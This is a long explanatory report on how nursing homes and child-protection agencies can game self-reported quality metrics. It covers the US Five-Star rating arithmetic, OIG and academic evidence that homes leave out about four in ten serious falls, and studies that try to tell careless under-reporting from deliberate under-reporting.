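# Gaming of outcome metrics in nursing-home ratings and child-welfare performance targets

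## What do the ratings and targets measure, and who supplies the numbers?

Nursing homes and child-protection agencies look after people who often cannot speak up for themselves, and governments use numbers to judge both. In the United States, every nursing home has a public rating of one to five stars. In England, inspectors look at how quickly a council assesses a child reported to be at risk, and how often the same child comes back to its attention. Federal reviewers in the United States ask similar questions about each state. In all of these systems, the organisations being judged supply much of the evidence. Gaming means improving a reported number without improving what it is meant to measure. It includes lying, but also many practices that are legal and some that are barely conscious.

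The nursing-home score is the Five-Star rating, which the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) launched in December 2008 on a website now called Care Compare. CMS is the US agency that runs public health insurance for older, disabled and poorer people. According to its *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), the rating is meant to give residents and families an easy way to tell good homes from bad ones. CMS's public page on the scheme, *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, describes five stars as quality "much above average" and one star as quality much below average, and advises families to visit a home as well.

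### How a nursing home gets its stars

CMS first gives each home three separate ratings, for inspections, staffing and quality measures, each from one to five stars. The overall rating is not their average. It is a short sum:

1. Start with the inspection rating.
2. Add a star if the staffing rating is five; take one away if it is one.
3. Add a star if the quality-measure rating is five; take one away if it is one.

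The overall rating cannot go above five stars or below one, and a home with a single inspection star can gain only one star from the other two ratings. CMS set that limit so that figures on staffing and quality would not outweigh what trained inspectors found on site. Until July 2022, a four-star staffing rating also earned the extra star in the second step, but CMS (2022) ended this to put more weight on staffing.

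A nursing home's overall rating starts with its inspection score, which comes from state inspectors rather than the home itself. Inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year and spend several days checking care, medication, kitchens and management against federal rules. Each fault they cite adds points according to its severity and how widespread it was, so a lower score is better. An isolated fault adds 4 points if it could have done more than minimal harm and 20 if it did harm someone. A fault that put residents in immediate jeopardy adds 50 or more. Faults found in complaint investigations also count. Because inspection practice varies from state to state, CMS ranks homes only against others in the same state. The best 10 percent get five stars, the worst 20 percent get one, and the remaining 70 percent are split evenly among two, three and four stars.

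Ratings now use fewer but more recent inspections. Until 2025 CMS used the last three, but inspections stopped for more than a year during the pandemic and the federal inspection budget had been flat since 2015, so some of the oldest results were more than 45 months old. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) dropped the oldest of the three starting in July 2025, with the latest inspection now given 75 percent of the weight and the one before it 25 percent. CMS expected ratings to change for roughly one home in five.

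Staffing starts from payroll. Each quarter homes send CMS the hours their staff worked, and CMS turns these into six measures worth up to 380 points: three of nursing hours per resident per day and three of staff turnover. Payroll alone does not settle the score, because a home full of very frail people needs more nurses. CMS therefore adjusts the hours:

adjusted hours = (reported hours ÷ case-mix hours) × national average hours

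Case-mix hours are the nursing time that a home's residents would be expected to take given their needs, according to a time study. CMS gets both the residents' needs and their number on a given day from assessments that the home itself submits, so the staffing rating also depends on the home's own description of its residents.

### The Minimum Data Set

Those assessments use the Minimum Data Set (MDS), a standard form covering each resident's health, including mobility, medication, mood and falls. The home's staff complete the form. Federal rules require a full assessment within 14 days of admission, after any significant change in the resident's condition and at least once a year, with a shorter review every quarter. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, a registered nurse must conduct or coordinate each assessment, and everyone who completes a portion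 must sign to certify its accuracy. Anyone who knowingly certifies a material falsehood risks a civil penalty with a base maximum of $1,000, adjusted annually.

Residents neither fill in the form nor certify it. Staff interview them for certain items, and *MDS Training Session 1 Interviews Section A*, from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), lists an appendix of the federal manual on interviewing residents so that they are better heard. But staff write down the answers that reach CMS, and they do not need a resident's agreement to record whether she fell.

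Most of the quality measures come from this form. In the 2023 design, ten of the fifteen did, including the shares of long-stay residents (those in the home for more than 100 days) with pressure ulcers, with urinary infections and with a fall that caused major injury. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the health department's auditor, found that homes left 43 percent of serious falls off the form. The other five measures came from Medicare claims, the bills that hospitals and others send to the public insurer. They covered unplanned hospital stays, emergency visits and successful returns home. A home cannot remove a hospital's claim, but CMS adjusts the hospital and emergency measures for how sick the residents were, and part of that information comes from the first MDS assessment.

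Measures from the MDS, the form the home fills in itself, account for about 59 percent of the 2,300 points available and claims measures for 41 percent, once CMS has scaled the short-stay points up to match the long-stay ones. The split is closer than the count of ten MDS measures to five claims measures because each claims measure can earn 150 points and most MDS measures only 100. Under the thresholds in the 2023 guide, a home with perfect marks on every MDS measure and the worst possible on every claims measure would have scored about 1,448 points and earned four stars. A home with the reverse results would have scored 1,151 points and earned two stars. No real home has either set of results, but the two-star gap gives a fair idea of how much more the MDS measures can affect a rating.

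CMS keeps changing the measures. It introduced or respecified four in January 2025, according to LeadingAge New York's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Technical Users' Guide Effective January 2025* (2024), a notice from an association of care providers. It has also revised its measure of antipsychotic drugs, which homes can misuse to sedate difficult residents. CMS used to take the share of long-stay residents on these drugs from the MDS alone. For the version due on Care Compare from January 2026, it added claims and insurers' records, and the national figure rose from 14.64 to 16.98 percent. Not all of the increase is due to under-reporting by homes, since the MDS asks only about the previous seven days and claims cover the whole stay. The new version also uses claims to check the diagnoses, such as schizophrenia, that exclude a resident from the count.

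CMS also periodically raises the scores needed for each quality-measure star by half of the average improvement since the last adjustment. *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh* (2026), from the nursing-home trade association AHCA/NCAL, reports the latest increase. A home whose scores do not change can therefore lose a star, even if other homes improved only their reporting and not their care.

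### From three stars to five

At its latest inspection, Harrow Lane, an invented home, had five isolated faults at 4 points each and three that were more widespread at 8 points each, for a total of 44 points. Its previous inspection totaled 24 points, so its weighted score is 0.75 × 44 + 0.25 × 24 = 39. If that score places it 45 percent of the way down its state's ranking, counting from the best, it gets three inspection stars, because the three-star band runs from about 33 to 57 percent.

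The home reports 4.2 nursing hours per resident per day. The expected figure given its residents' needs is 3.5 and the national average is 3.8, so the adjusted figure is 4.2 ÷ 3.5 × 3.8 = 4.56 hours. That earns 90 of 100 points on the 2023 scale. Good results on the other five staffing measures bring the total to 330, above the 320 then needed for five stars in staffing. This raises the home's overall rating from three stars to four.

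Harrow Lane scores 1,560 points on quality measures, above the 1,523 at which five stars began. This raises its overall rating from four stars to five, so families now see "much above average" for a home that inspectors rated about average.

The last star is fragile. Say that 80 of the 1,560 points come from the falls measure, because the home's MDS entries put it in the second-best fifth of homes nationally. If a few more falls had gone onto the form and moved it to the second-worst fifth, it would have had 40 points for falls and 1,520 in total. That is three points short, and the overall rating would have been four. (CMS has since revised the cut-offs, but the sum works in the same way.)

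A five-star rating can help a home qualify for a lighter inspection, which CMS (2026) announced for high-performing homes starting in September 2026. About 12 percent of homes would qualify at first. According to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for long-term care medicine, the lighter inspection takes roughly half the time, with fewer inspectors and a smaller sample of residents. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Announces Risk-Based Surveys Expanding Nationwide* (2026) lists the conditions that disqualify a home, which include fewer than five stars overall, an inspection score worse than the state's median, any recent citation for actual harm, and a failed audit of its payroll or MDS data. Harrow Lane, at 45 percent and with no harm citations, could qualify. The figures it reported about itself would then have helped to reduce outside scrutiny. The audits are a real safeguard, and so is the inspectors'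 power to return to the full procedure when complaints come in.

A CMS (2026) alert to state agencies said that from 25 February 2026 Care Compare would no longer show families the number of complaint allegations or incidents reported by each home, while CMS reconsidered how to present them. The site still shows citations that result from complaint investigations.

### Child protection in England and the United States

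In England, local councils run child protection, and national guidance sets their deadlines. If a council accepts a report of concern from a teacher, doctor or neighbour as a referral, a social worker has one working day to decide what should happen next. Since 2013, the council has then had up to 45 working days to complete an assessment of the child. Under the older rules, it had seven working days (later ten) for an initial assessment and 35 for a fuller "core" assessment. Another measure is the re-referral rate, the share of referrals that arrive within twelve months of an earlier one about the same child. A high rate suggests that the council closed cases too soon. A low rate is harder to interpret, since it may mean that families got help, that people stopped reporting, or that the council recorded the second report as something other than a referral.

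Councils supply these figures themselves, in a yearly return to the Department for Education and in lists of cases for Ofsted, the inspectorate for children's services. Ofsted's inspectors also read case files and talk to social workers and families before they reach a verdict, and a council rated "inadequate" can lose control of the service. But the council decides whether a phone call counts as a referral, and that decision determines when timing starts and what can later count as a re-referral.

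The American counterpart is the Child and Family Services Reviews, which the Children's Bureau, an office of the federal health department, has carried out in rounds since 2001. The reviews assess whether each state keeps children safe, finds them permanent homes and meets their families' needs. Statewide indicators include how many children are maltreated again within twelve months, how many leave foster care for a permanent home within a year, and how many of those later return to care. State agencies supply the data for the indicators. Reviewers also examine a sample of cases and conduct interviews. A state that falls short has to carry out an improvement plan and can lose federal money if the plan fails. Repeat maltreatment counts only when the agency has confirmed both reports, so here too the agency under review makes decisions that affect its own result.

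### Why such numbers drift, and how

The worry that targets distort measures is older than any of these systems. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". His example was the link between interest rates and money that the Bank of England had found in past data, which stopped holding once policy relied on it. The most quoted version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.

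The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes. The more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the Nixon administration's drive against crime, whose main effect, he thought, had been to make police record fewer offences and downgrade others to less serious classes. Under Goodhart's law the indicator becomes less informative, and Campbell's law adds that the service itself is damaged. Both describe a tendency, but its size has to be estimated from data.

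Gaming takes four main forms, and they differ in what an outsider could hope to catch.

*Misreporting* means leaving an event out or recording it falsely. Suppose a resident of Harrow Lane falls, breaks her hip and goes to hospital, and the nurse who completes her next MDS records no fall with injury. The nurse may be lying or may never have seen the hospital's notes, but the falls measure improves either way. Somebody who compares the MDS with the hospital's bill can find the discrepancy.

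*Reclassification* moves a real event or person into a category that the measure does not count. For example, when a school reports a child to the council for the second time in five months, a manager might log the call as "information received", which keeps it out of the re-referral rate. The call is still on record, but an auditor would have to read it and disagree with the label to detect the reclassification.

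*Diverting effort* means focusing on work that a metric measures and neglecting work that it doesn't. For example, a social-work team with eleven assessments near the 45-day deadline might cancel a week of visits to families it already supports so that it can finish all eleven on time. The team reports every date correctly. The children who miss visits are worse off, but this would not show up in the deadline figures because no deadline applied to them.

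*Choosing easier cases* changes who is counted. To raise its rate of successful returns to the community, a home can admit people recovering from planned knee surgery and turn away a man with dementia and three recent hospital stays by claiming it has no bed. CMS's adjustment for patients' health should offset some of the advantage, but only for differences that appear in its data. Checking the home's records against claims would not reveal the practice, because the man it turned away is not in them.

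## How much harm do nursing homes leave out of their reports?

Falls are the easiest of these events to check from outside, because a hospital that treats a serious one bills Medicare. Hospital billing staff want to get paid and have no stake in a nursing home's score, so Prachi Sanghavi, a public-health researcher at the University of Chicago, treats the bills as the more objective record, as she explains in UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website*. She and her colleagues have compared hospital bills with the MDS for several hundred thousand injuries and infections, and OIG has done the same for a year of falls. Both found that homes leave out roughly four in ten of the falls that put a resident in hospital with a serious injury.

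### Matching hospital bills to the home's own form

The federal version of the check, in HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), has four steps (HHS is the federal health department):

1. Go through Medicare's hospital bills and keep those with a code for a fall and a code for an injury that CMS classes as major: a broken bone, a dislocated joint, a closed head injury with altered consciousness, or a subdural hematoma, which is bleeding between the brain and the skull.
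2. Look up each patient's Medicare number in the MDS records. A home must complete a discharge assessment whenever a resident goes into hospital, so if one exists within a day of the admission, count the patient as a resident of that home.
3. Read the item on that assessment that asks how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the last one. If the home entered none, count the fall as unreported.
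4. Divide the unreported falls by all the matched falls.

Suppose the Harrow Lane resident who broke her hip went into hospital on 3 March. The hospital's bill carries codes for a fall and a fractured hip, but on the home's discharge assessment for the same date, the nurse entered zero for falls with major injury. This counts as one unreported fall. The nurse may not have known on 3 March that the hip was broken, but the home has 14 days to complete the assessment and 14 more to send it, and CMS expects staff to correct it if they later learn the injury was worse than they thought. Most homes get the chance to learn this, because 86 percent of residents who left hospital alive after such a fall went back to the home where they fell, according to a companion report, HHS OIG's *Serious Falls Resulting in Hospitalization Among Medicare-Enrolled Nursing Home Residents* (2025).

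Because the check starts from the bill, it can find falls that staff never entered in the MDS. In 2014 CMS compared assessments with medical records in 25 volunteer homes, and 26 percent of the assessments disagreed with the record about whether a resident had suffered a major injury in a fall. But the auditors chose their cases from the MDS, so they may have missed falls that were never entered there, as Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry point out in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls* (2019).

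### What the federal auditors found

HHS OIG identified 42,236 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 that put a Medicare-enrolled resident in hospital with a major injury. Nursing homes failed to report 18,369 of them, or 43 percent. In the companion report, which also counts 628 falls that had no matching discharge assessment, nine in ten falls broke a bone and 1,911 residents died during the hospital stay. Medicare and its enrollees paid more than $800 million for the hospital care.

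OIG had already made the same comparison for home health agencies, which treat patients in their own homes. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found that the agencies had not reported 55 percent of the falls it examined.

HHS OIG also broke the nursing-home figures down by type of home:

| Type of home | Falls in hospital bills | Share the homes did not report |
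|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 31,123 | 45% |
| Nonprofit | 8,726 | 39% |
| Government-owned | 2,033 | 33% |
| Part of a chain | 27,988 | 45% |
| Independent | 14,248 | 41% |
| 90 beds or fewer | 11,197 | 42% |
| More than 160 beds | 9,174 | 45% |
| Rural | 10,483 | 31% |
| Not rural | 31,532 | 48% |

The share of serious falls that homes left out varied little with their size, and more with their location than with their ownership. The lowest share was 21 percent, in South Dakota. It was 24 percent in Vermont and 25 percent in North Dakota, but 60 percent in Nevada, 61 percent in California and 64 percent in Washington, DC. OIG suggested that some states may train or inspect their homes in ways that keep the forms more accurate, though it did not test the idea.

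These comparisons don't adjust for differences in residents between types of home. Homes left out 54 percent of falls among short-stay residents and 27 percent among long-stay residents, so any group of homes with many short-stay patients will look worse. Sanghavi and colleagues, using older data, modeled the two kinds of stay separately and adjusted for residents' age, race, health and severity of injury. Government-owned homes were still about 5 to 7 percentage points more likely than for-profit homes to report a fall. The raw gap in the federal figures is 12 points, so perhaps half of it reflects who lives in the homes and where the homes are. The Five-Star rating counts only long-stay falls, so the 27 percent omission rate is more relevant to it than the 43 percent.

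Five-star homes left out 45 percent of their serious falls and one-star homes 43 percent, so a home's star rating was almost no guide to how fully it reported them. Homes with lower published fall rates left out a larger share. Homes where no more than 2 percent of long-stay residents had a serious fall, according to Care Compare, had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that HHS OIG found in the bills. Homes with a published rate of 5 percent or more had left out about one-third.

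One nonprofit home in New York with more than 200 beds had 13 serious falls in the year and reported three. Care Compare listed its fall rate as 1.3 percent, against a national average of 3.4 percent, and gave it five stars overall. A family looking for a highly rated nonprofit home with a low fall rate could easily have chosen it.

### The earlier record from Chicago

In the earlier Chicago study, Sanghavi and colleagues matched hospital bills to MDS forms for January 2011 to September 2015, using the records of everyone in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals directly. Their matching rules were stricter than OIG's. The home had to have discharged the resident to a hospital no more than a day before the admission, and the resident had to have returned to the same home within a day of leaving the hospital. The staff therefore had the resident in their care both before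 and after the hospital stay, which left little room to argue about whose job it was to report the fall. Homes had reported 57.5 percent of the 150,828 serious falls that Sanghavi and colleagues found. The unreported share, 42.5 percent, is almost the same as the 43 percent OIG found about a decade later.

The MDS also asks whether the resident has had any fall at all. Homes answered yes for about 77 percent of the serious falls, averaged across the study's four groups of residents and weighted by group size. The discharge form therefore showed no fall of any kind for roughly 23 percent of serious falls, and a fall without major injury for another 19 percent or so. In the terms used earlier, the 23 percent is plain misreporting, and much of the 19 percent looks more like reclassification, such as a broken hip entered as a lesser injury. This split is rough, because the fall on the form may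 have been a different, milder one from the same period.

Sanghavi and Chen's *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* extends the work to 2017 and examines how reporting of long-stay residents' falls varied across homes. Homes reported 60.0 percent of 98,669 serious falls. About 31 percent of homes reported fewer than half of their falls, averaging 33 percent. Another 30 percent reported at least four-fifths, averaging 94 percent. Since thousands of homes can report accurately, it is hard to argue that the form is simply too difficult to fill in.

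### Two homes with the same number of falls

Differences between homes in how much they report distort the ratings more than the low average reporting rate does. If every home left out 40 percent of its falls, the published rates would all be too low, but families could still use them to compare homes. Those comparisons become unreliable when some homes leave out a larger share than others.

Take two invented homes, Maple Court and Aldergate, with 100 long-stay residents each. Over a year, six residents in each home have one serious fall. Maple Court records five of the six and Aldergate records two. The published rate is roughly

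published rate = true rate × share of falls recorded

which gives 5 percent for Maple Court and 2 percent for Aldergate. A woman looking for a place for her father sees that the first is well above the national average of 3.4 percent and the second well below it, and she chooses Aldergate. He is as likely to fall there as at Maple Court, and if he does, the home will probably not report it. Aldergate could even have had twelve such falls, recorded a third of them and still come out ahead, at 4 percent.

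A similar pattern appears in the real data. The homes that recorded 33 percent of their falls and the homes that recorded 94 percent had nearly the same rate of falls in hospital bills, at 1.2 and 1.3 per 100 long-stay residents. Yet Sanghavi and Chen found that the average rates on the public website were 2.63 percent for the poor reporters and 3.71 percent for the good ones. The public rates still make the poor reporters look safer, but the gap is smaller than the one between Maple Court and Aldergate, partly because the public measure also counts falls that never produced a Medicare hospital bill.

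The published rate carries some information. In 2014 the fifth of homes with the most falls in hospital bills had 6.0 per 100 residents, and the fifth with the fewest had 1.1. According to Sanghavi and colleagues, the average published rates for those two groups were 4.14 and 2.65 percent. The first group's rate of serious falls was more than five times the second's, but its published rate was only about one and a half times as high. Across individual homes, the correlation between the two rates was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

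### Why low rates and missing falls go together

HHS OIG concluded from its own figures that a low published fall rate probably results from unreported falls rather than few falls. Part of the pattern behind that conclusion is arithmetic and would appear even if all homes were equally careless about reporting.

Suppose sixteen homes of 100 residents each have two serious falls in a year, and each fall has an even chance of being recorded on the form. On average, four homes will record neither fall, eight will record one and four will record both, so their published rates will be 0, 1 and 2 percent. The homes with the lowest rate will have left out all of their falls and those with the highest will have left out none, though the homes differ only by luck. Many real homes have about as few serious falls. In OIG's year, 69 percent of homes had three or fewer of these falls.

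Sanghavi and Chen ran a fairer test by grouping homes by the number of falls in hospital bills, which the homes did not supply. The homes with the fewest falls had recorded 62 percent of them, the middle group 65 percent and the homes with the most 68 percent. That is a gap of six points, compared with about thirty when OIG sorted by the published rate. Homes where residents fall less often seem to report about as well as other homes, or slightly worse. So the federal figures are not good evidence that homes with low published rates are unusually dishonest as a group. But OIG's practical point still holds, because families see only the published rate, and a low rate is weak evidence of few falls whether it results from carelessness, luck or intent.

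Chance does not explain all of the spread between homes either. The homes that Sanghavi and Chen studied had about eight serious falls each over seven years. If every home had exactly eight and every fall had the same 60 percent chance of being reported, about 17 percent of homes would report fewer than half of their falls and about 11 percent would report four-fifths or more. The actual shares were 31 and 30 percent. Some of the excess comes from homes with only one or two falls, whose reporting rates are likely to be extreme. But the 17-point gap between rural and other homes in the federal study is based on 42,000 falls, too many for chance to explain it.

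### Pressure ulcers and infections

A nurse can usually say when a fall happened, but pressure ulcers, the sores caused by lying or sitting too long in one position, develop gradually, and infections need a diagnosis. The Chicago group ran the same comparison on pressure ulcers and infections.

In *Accuracy of Pressure Ulcer Events in US Nursing Home Ratings* (2022), Chen, Gleason and Sanghavi used hospital bills from 2011 to 2017 that listed a pressure ulcer as present when the patient arrived. They included ulcers from stage 2, an open but shallow sore, to stage 4, where bone, tendon or muscle is exposed. They were lenient with the homes, counting an ulcer as reported if the home's assessment listed any pressure ulcer, even at the wrong severity.

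*Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings*, by Chen, Gleason and colleagues, examined urinary tract infections and pneumonia over the same years. The researchers chose this pair because urinary tract infections in long-stay residents count toward the star rating and pneumonia does not.

| Condition on the hospital bill | Residents | Cases | Share the home reported |
|---|---|---|---|
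| Pressure ulcer, stages 2–4 | Short-stay | 173,043 | 70.2% |
| Pressure ulcer, stages 2–4 | Long-stay | 137,315 | 59.7% |
| Urinary infection | Short-stay | 107,856 | 29.1% |
| Urinary infection | Long-stay | 142,050 | 19.2% |
| Pneumonia | Short-stay | 93,087 | 66.0% |
| Pneumonia | Long-stay | 90,052 | 70.6% |

Homes were far more likely to report severe ulcers than mild ones. Among long-stay residents hospitalized mainly for an ulcer, homes had reported 33 percent of stage 2 ulcers, 67 percent of stage 3 and 87 percent of stage 4. The researchers suggest that deep wounds are easier to see. The public figure would then be most complete for severe ulcers and least complete for mild ones, which better care could still keep from getting worse.

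The reporting rates for urinary infections look very low, but they are also the least reliable figures in the table. To enter a urinary infection on the MDS, a home needs a clinician's diagnosis, a symptom, a significant laboratory result and treatment, all within the past 30 days. Hospitals sometimes diagnose urinary infections in older people who have bacteria in the urine but no symptoms, so some of the missing infections may never have met the form's definition. When Chen and colleagues also counted entries on the first assessment after the resident returned from hospital, the reported share rose to 62.4 percent for short-stay and 54.7 percent for long-stay residents, which still left 42 percent of infections unreported overall. Some of those later entries may refer to new infections, so the true share probably lies between the two counts.

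The best evidence in the infection study comes from the bills nursing homes send Medicare for short-term care, not from hospitals. In 711,993 cases, a home listed a urinary infection among the main diagnoses on its bill. In 21 percent of those cases, the same home had not recorded the infection on any MDS assessment for the same billing period. The same was true of 18 percent of 818,840 pneumonia cases. The homes plainly had the information, because they had used it to bill. The mismatch was smaller for pressure ulcers, at 7.3 percent of 42,467 cases.

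A nursing home that reports its falls fully may not do the same for pressure ulcers (bedsores). Sanghavi and Chen found that in states where homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their pressure ulcers.

### What hospital bills cannot check

These studies count only harm that led to a hospital admission. If a resident breaks a wrist and goes home from the emergency department the same evening, the home should still report the fall, but the matching will not pick it up. The matching also leaves out residents without Medicare. Because of these gaps, HHS OIG declined to estimate what the published fall rates would have been if homes had reported everything. Milder falls could be reported better or worse than the ones in the bills, so it would be a mistake to multiply the national 3.4 percent by some factor to get the true rate. Clinical notes might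 help identify these milder falls. Graham, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ACCURACY OF MINIMUM DATA SET FALL ASSESSMENTS IN LONG-TERM CARE RESIDENTS*, wrote a program that searches the notes of 114 long-term care homes for veterans, and a manual check on 200 patients confirmed 99 percent of the falls it flagged. However, staff inside the veterans' system write those notes, so the notes are less independent than a bill from an outside hospital.

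Hospital bills also contain mistakes. If a hospital omits the code for a fall, that fall drops out of the total. This changes the share that homes reported only if hospitals omit codes more often for residents whose homes also fail to report falls. Sanghavi and colleagues thought this unlikely, since hospitals and homes file separately and for different reasons. A code for a serious fall that never happened is more worrying, because an accurate home would then appear to have left out a fall. For such errors to explain the whole gap, about four in ten of the hospitals' codes for serious falls would have to be wrong.

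The Chicago data allow a partial check on the hospital codes and the matching. Homes also record on the MDS whether a new resident fell in the month before moving in. When a hospital bill showed such a fall, homes had recorded it 94.3 percent of the time, which suggests that the codes and the matching work well for falls that happened elsewhere. But staff often learn about earlier falls from the hospital's own papers, and the MDS item does not cover how bad the injury was.

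Matching on dates can wrongly count some falls as unreported. Someone who finishes a short stay, goes home and falls there that evening could be mistaken for a resident whose fall the nursing home left out. The Chicago rules exclude her because the nursing home did not discharge her to a hospital, and the missing share under those rules was still 42.5 percent. If cases like hers had inflated the federal figure by much, the two figures should have differed more.

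Hospital bills may overstate how many severe ulcers began before admission, because Medicare may pay a hospital more for a severe ulcer that the patient already had on arrival. A CMS investigation found that hospitals had wrongly marked as present on arrival about 9.5 percent of severe ulcers listed as secondary diagnoses, according to Chen and colleagues. Some of the ulcers that homes appear to have missed will therefore have started in hospital, but an error of that size is much too small to explain the gap. Coding problems will also affect CMS's planned new falls measure, which combines claims with the MDS, as HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) notes.

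A mismatch between a bill and a form does not show what the nurse knew when she filled in the form, and HHS OIG did not try to find out why homes left out the falls.

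## Is the under-reporting deliberate?

A nursing home may leave a broken hip off its reporting form because a manager wants to protect the home's star rating, or because nobody passed the hospital's letter to the nurse who fills in the form. The hospital's bill is the same in both cases, so it can't show which happened. Patterns across thousands of homes are more informative, because deliberate omissions should be more common where they would improve a home's rating, while careless ones shouldn't. For falls, these patterns mostly suggest carelessness. The evidence of deliberate misreporting is more direct for schizophrenia, a diagnosis that excludes a resident from one of the quality measures, because staff at some homes told inspectors they had added it to improve the rating.

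### Do homes hide the falls that cost them stars?

Homes leave out 27 percent of long-stay falls and 54 percent of short-stay falls, but only long-stay falls count toward the Five-Star rating. A home that knew this and wanted a higher rating would leave out a larger share of long-stay falls than of short-stay falls. Care Compare also shows a falls rate for short stays, which gives homes a weaker reason to keep that rate low too.

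The likelier explanation is that staff know long-stay residents better and so hear about their injuries, whereas they may hardly know someone who is there briefly to recover from surgery. HHS OIG also found that homes did not report 48 percent of men's falls and 41 percent of women's, and 55 percent of falls by residents under 65 compared with 38 percent for those aged 85 and over. The rating treats all of these falls alike, so wanting a higher rating doesn't explain the differences, though the mix of short and long stays may explain part of them.

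Nursing homes fail to report more than half of short-stay falls, which don't affect their star ratings, and a quarter of long-stay falls, which do. If neglect alone can explain the short-stay omissions, it can also explain the smaller share of long-stay ones, though a home could still be hiding those on purpose.

Overall star ratings are a weaker test. Omission rates were similar at five-star homes (45 percent) and one-star homes (43 percent), which is some evidence against hiding falls being a common route to five stars. However, the falls measure is worth at most 100 of the 2,300 quality points, so even a home that hid every fall would rarely gain a star from that alone. Opposite effects could also cancel out, since poorly rated homes have the most to gain from hiding falls and some highly rated homes may have earned their ratings by hiding them.

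One comparison weakly suggests that some of the under-reporting is deliberate. In the Chicago group's infection study, homes reported pneumonia far more fully than urinary infections. The gap was 37 points among short-stay patients, for whom neither infection counts toward the stars, and probably reflects the form's strict definition of a urinary infection. Among long-stay residents, whose urinary infections do count, the gap was 51 points. The rating could account for some of the extra 14 points, but so could a difference in the residents, if more of the long-stay ones had bacteria in the urine without being ill.

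OIG did not look into motives, but CMS noted in its reply that inspectors who find a pattern of knowingly false entries should refer the home to OIG for investigation.

### The California estimate of inflated ratings

Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) made the best-known attempt to detect inflation statistically, in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*. They combined the CMS ratings of 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013 with the homes' financial accounts and complaints filed with the state's health department. In those years homes reported their own staffing and quality measures, so the inspection was the only part of the rating they did not supply.

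Han and colleagues found that homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, while homes with five made $16.88. For a home of 87 residents, the sample average, the difference is about $205,000 a year. They also found that the more a home stood to gain from a higher rating, the more stars its self-reported figures tended to add to its inspection rating.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Han and colleagues calculated how much each home could gain from its inspection rating alone. A home with five inspection stars has nothing to gain and cannot rise, while a home with three has the most to gain and can rise by two. Homes with more to gain would therefore tend to rise more even if every home in California reported honestly. The stars may not cause the extra profit either, since a well-run home could earn both.

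Next they compared the ratings with each other and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between inspection ratings and self-reported ratings in the same year, and a slightly negative one (−0.094) between self-reported ratings and the next year's inspection. If a home's own figures reflected real improvement, inspectors should have noticed it too. But inspectors look at things like kitchens and management that the quality measures leave out, so honest figures could also produce a weak correlation. The staffing and quality ratings were just as weakly correlated with each other, which is odd if the same homes were inflating both.

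Inspections are an imperfect measure of quality. According to *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, homes change their behavior in several ways for an inspection and drop nearly all of the changes as soon as it ends. The inspection ratings still predict which homes are better than others, and Han and colleagues used them for that purpose.

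Complaints are the strongest evidence that the under-reporting is deliberate. Among homes with five stars overall, those with five inspection stars averaged 2.4 complaints, those with four averaged 2.8, and those with three, which had reached five through their self-reported figures, averaged 4.1. Homes with three inspection stars that stayed at three overall averaged 4.6, and the study found no significant difference in complaints between three-star homes that climbed and those that didn't. The inspection rating predicted complaints, and the extra stars seemed to add little to that prediction.

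Homes with four inspection stars that gained a fifth are an exception in the same data. They had fewer complaints (2.8) than those that stayed at four (3.5), and the study found the difference statistically significant, so some of those extra stars probably went to better homes. Complaints and inspection scores also overlap, because CMS counts faults found in complaint investigations toward the inspection score.

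Only after all this did Han and colleagues estimate how many homes inflate their ratings:

1. Pick out yearly records that look honest, meaning that the home's own figures did not raise its overall rating and it drew fewer complaints than the median for homes that rated themselves similarly. There were 1,345.
2. From these, work out the rating to expect from a home's size, ownership, local competition and a few other traits.
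3. Apply the result to the other 3,033 records, and tag a home as a likely inflator if its actual rating is above the highest one the model allows.

With a 95 percent confidence interval, 184 of the 3,033 records (6.07 percent) were above the limit. With a 90 percent interval, 379 records (12.5 percent) were above it. The study later appeared in a journal as *Winning at All Costs* (2018). Chief Healthcare Executive's *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services* gives the study's range as 6 to 8.5 percent.

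The figure of "at least 6 percent of homes" comes from 184 records, which are 6 percent of those under suspicion and about 4 percent of all 4,378. Each record covers one home in one year, so the same home could appear up to five times. The model also has no information about the care itself, so it would flag a large for-profit home that had become excellent and miss a small nonprofit that lied to get an unsurprising rating. The 6 percent measures surprisingly high ratings, and the true share of cheats could be higher or lower.

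Han and colleagues also found that large homes were the most likely to inflate. But they counted complaints per home, and a home with 200 residents will get more complaints than a home with 40. Few large homes could therefore pass the test for the honest group, so some of the link with size comes from the method.

In UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*, Yaraghi said that a relatively small number of the country's roughly 15,000 nursing homes inflate their ratings. If that is right, deliberate inflation can't be the main reason for the unreported falls, since about three in ten homes did not report more than half of theirs.

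### How a diagnosis removes a resident from the count

Antipsychotic drugs raise the risk of death in older people with dementia. CMS has published each home's rate of use since July 2012 and has counted it in the star rating since 2015. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, for whom the drugs may be appropriate. Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood, so a first diagnosis at 85 is unusual.

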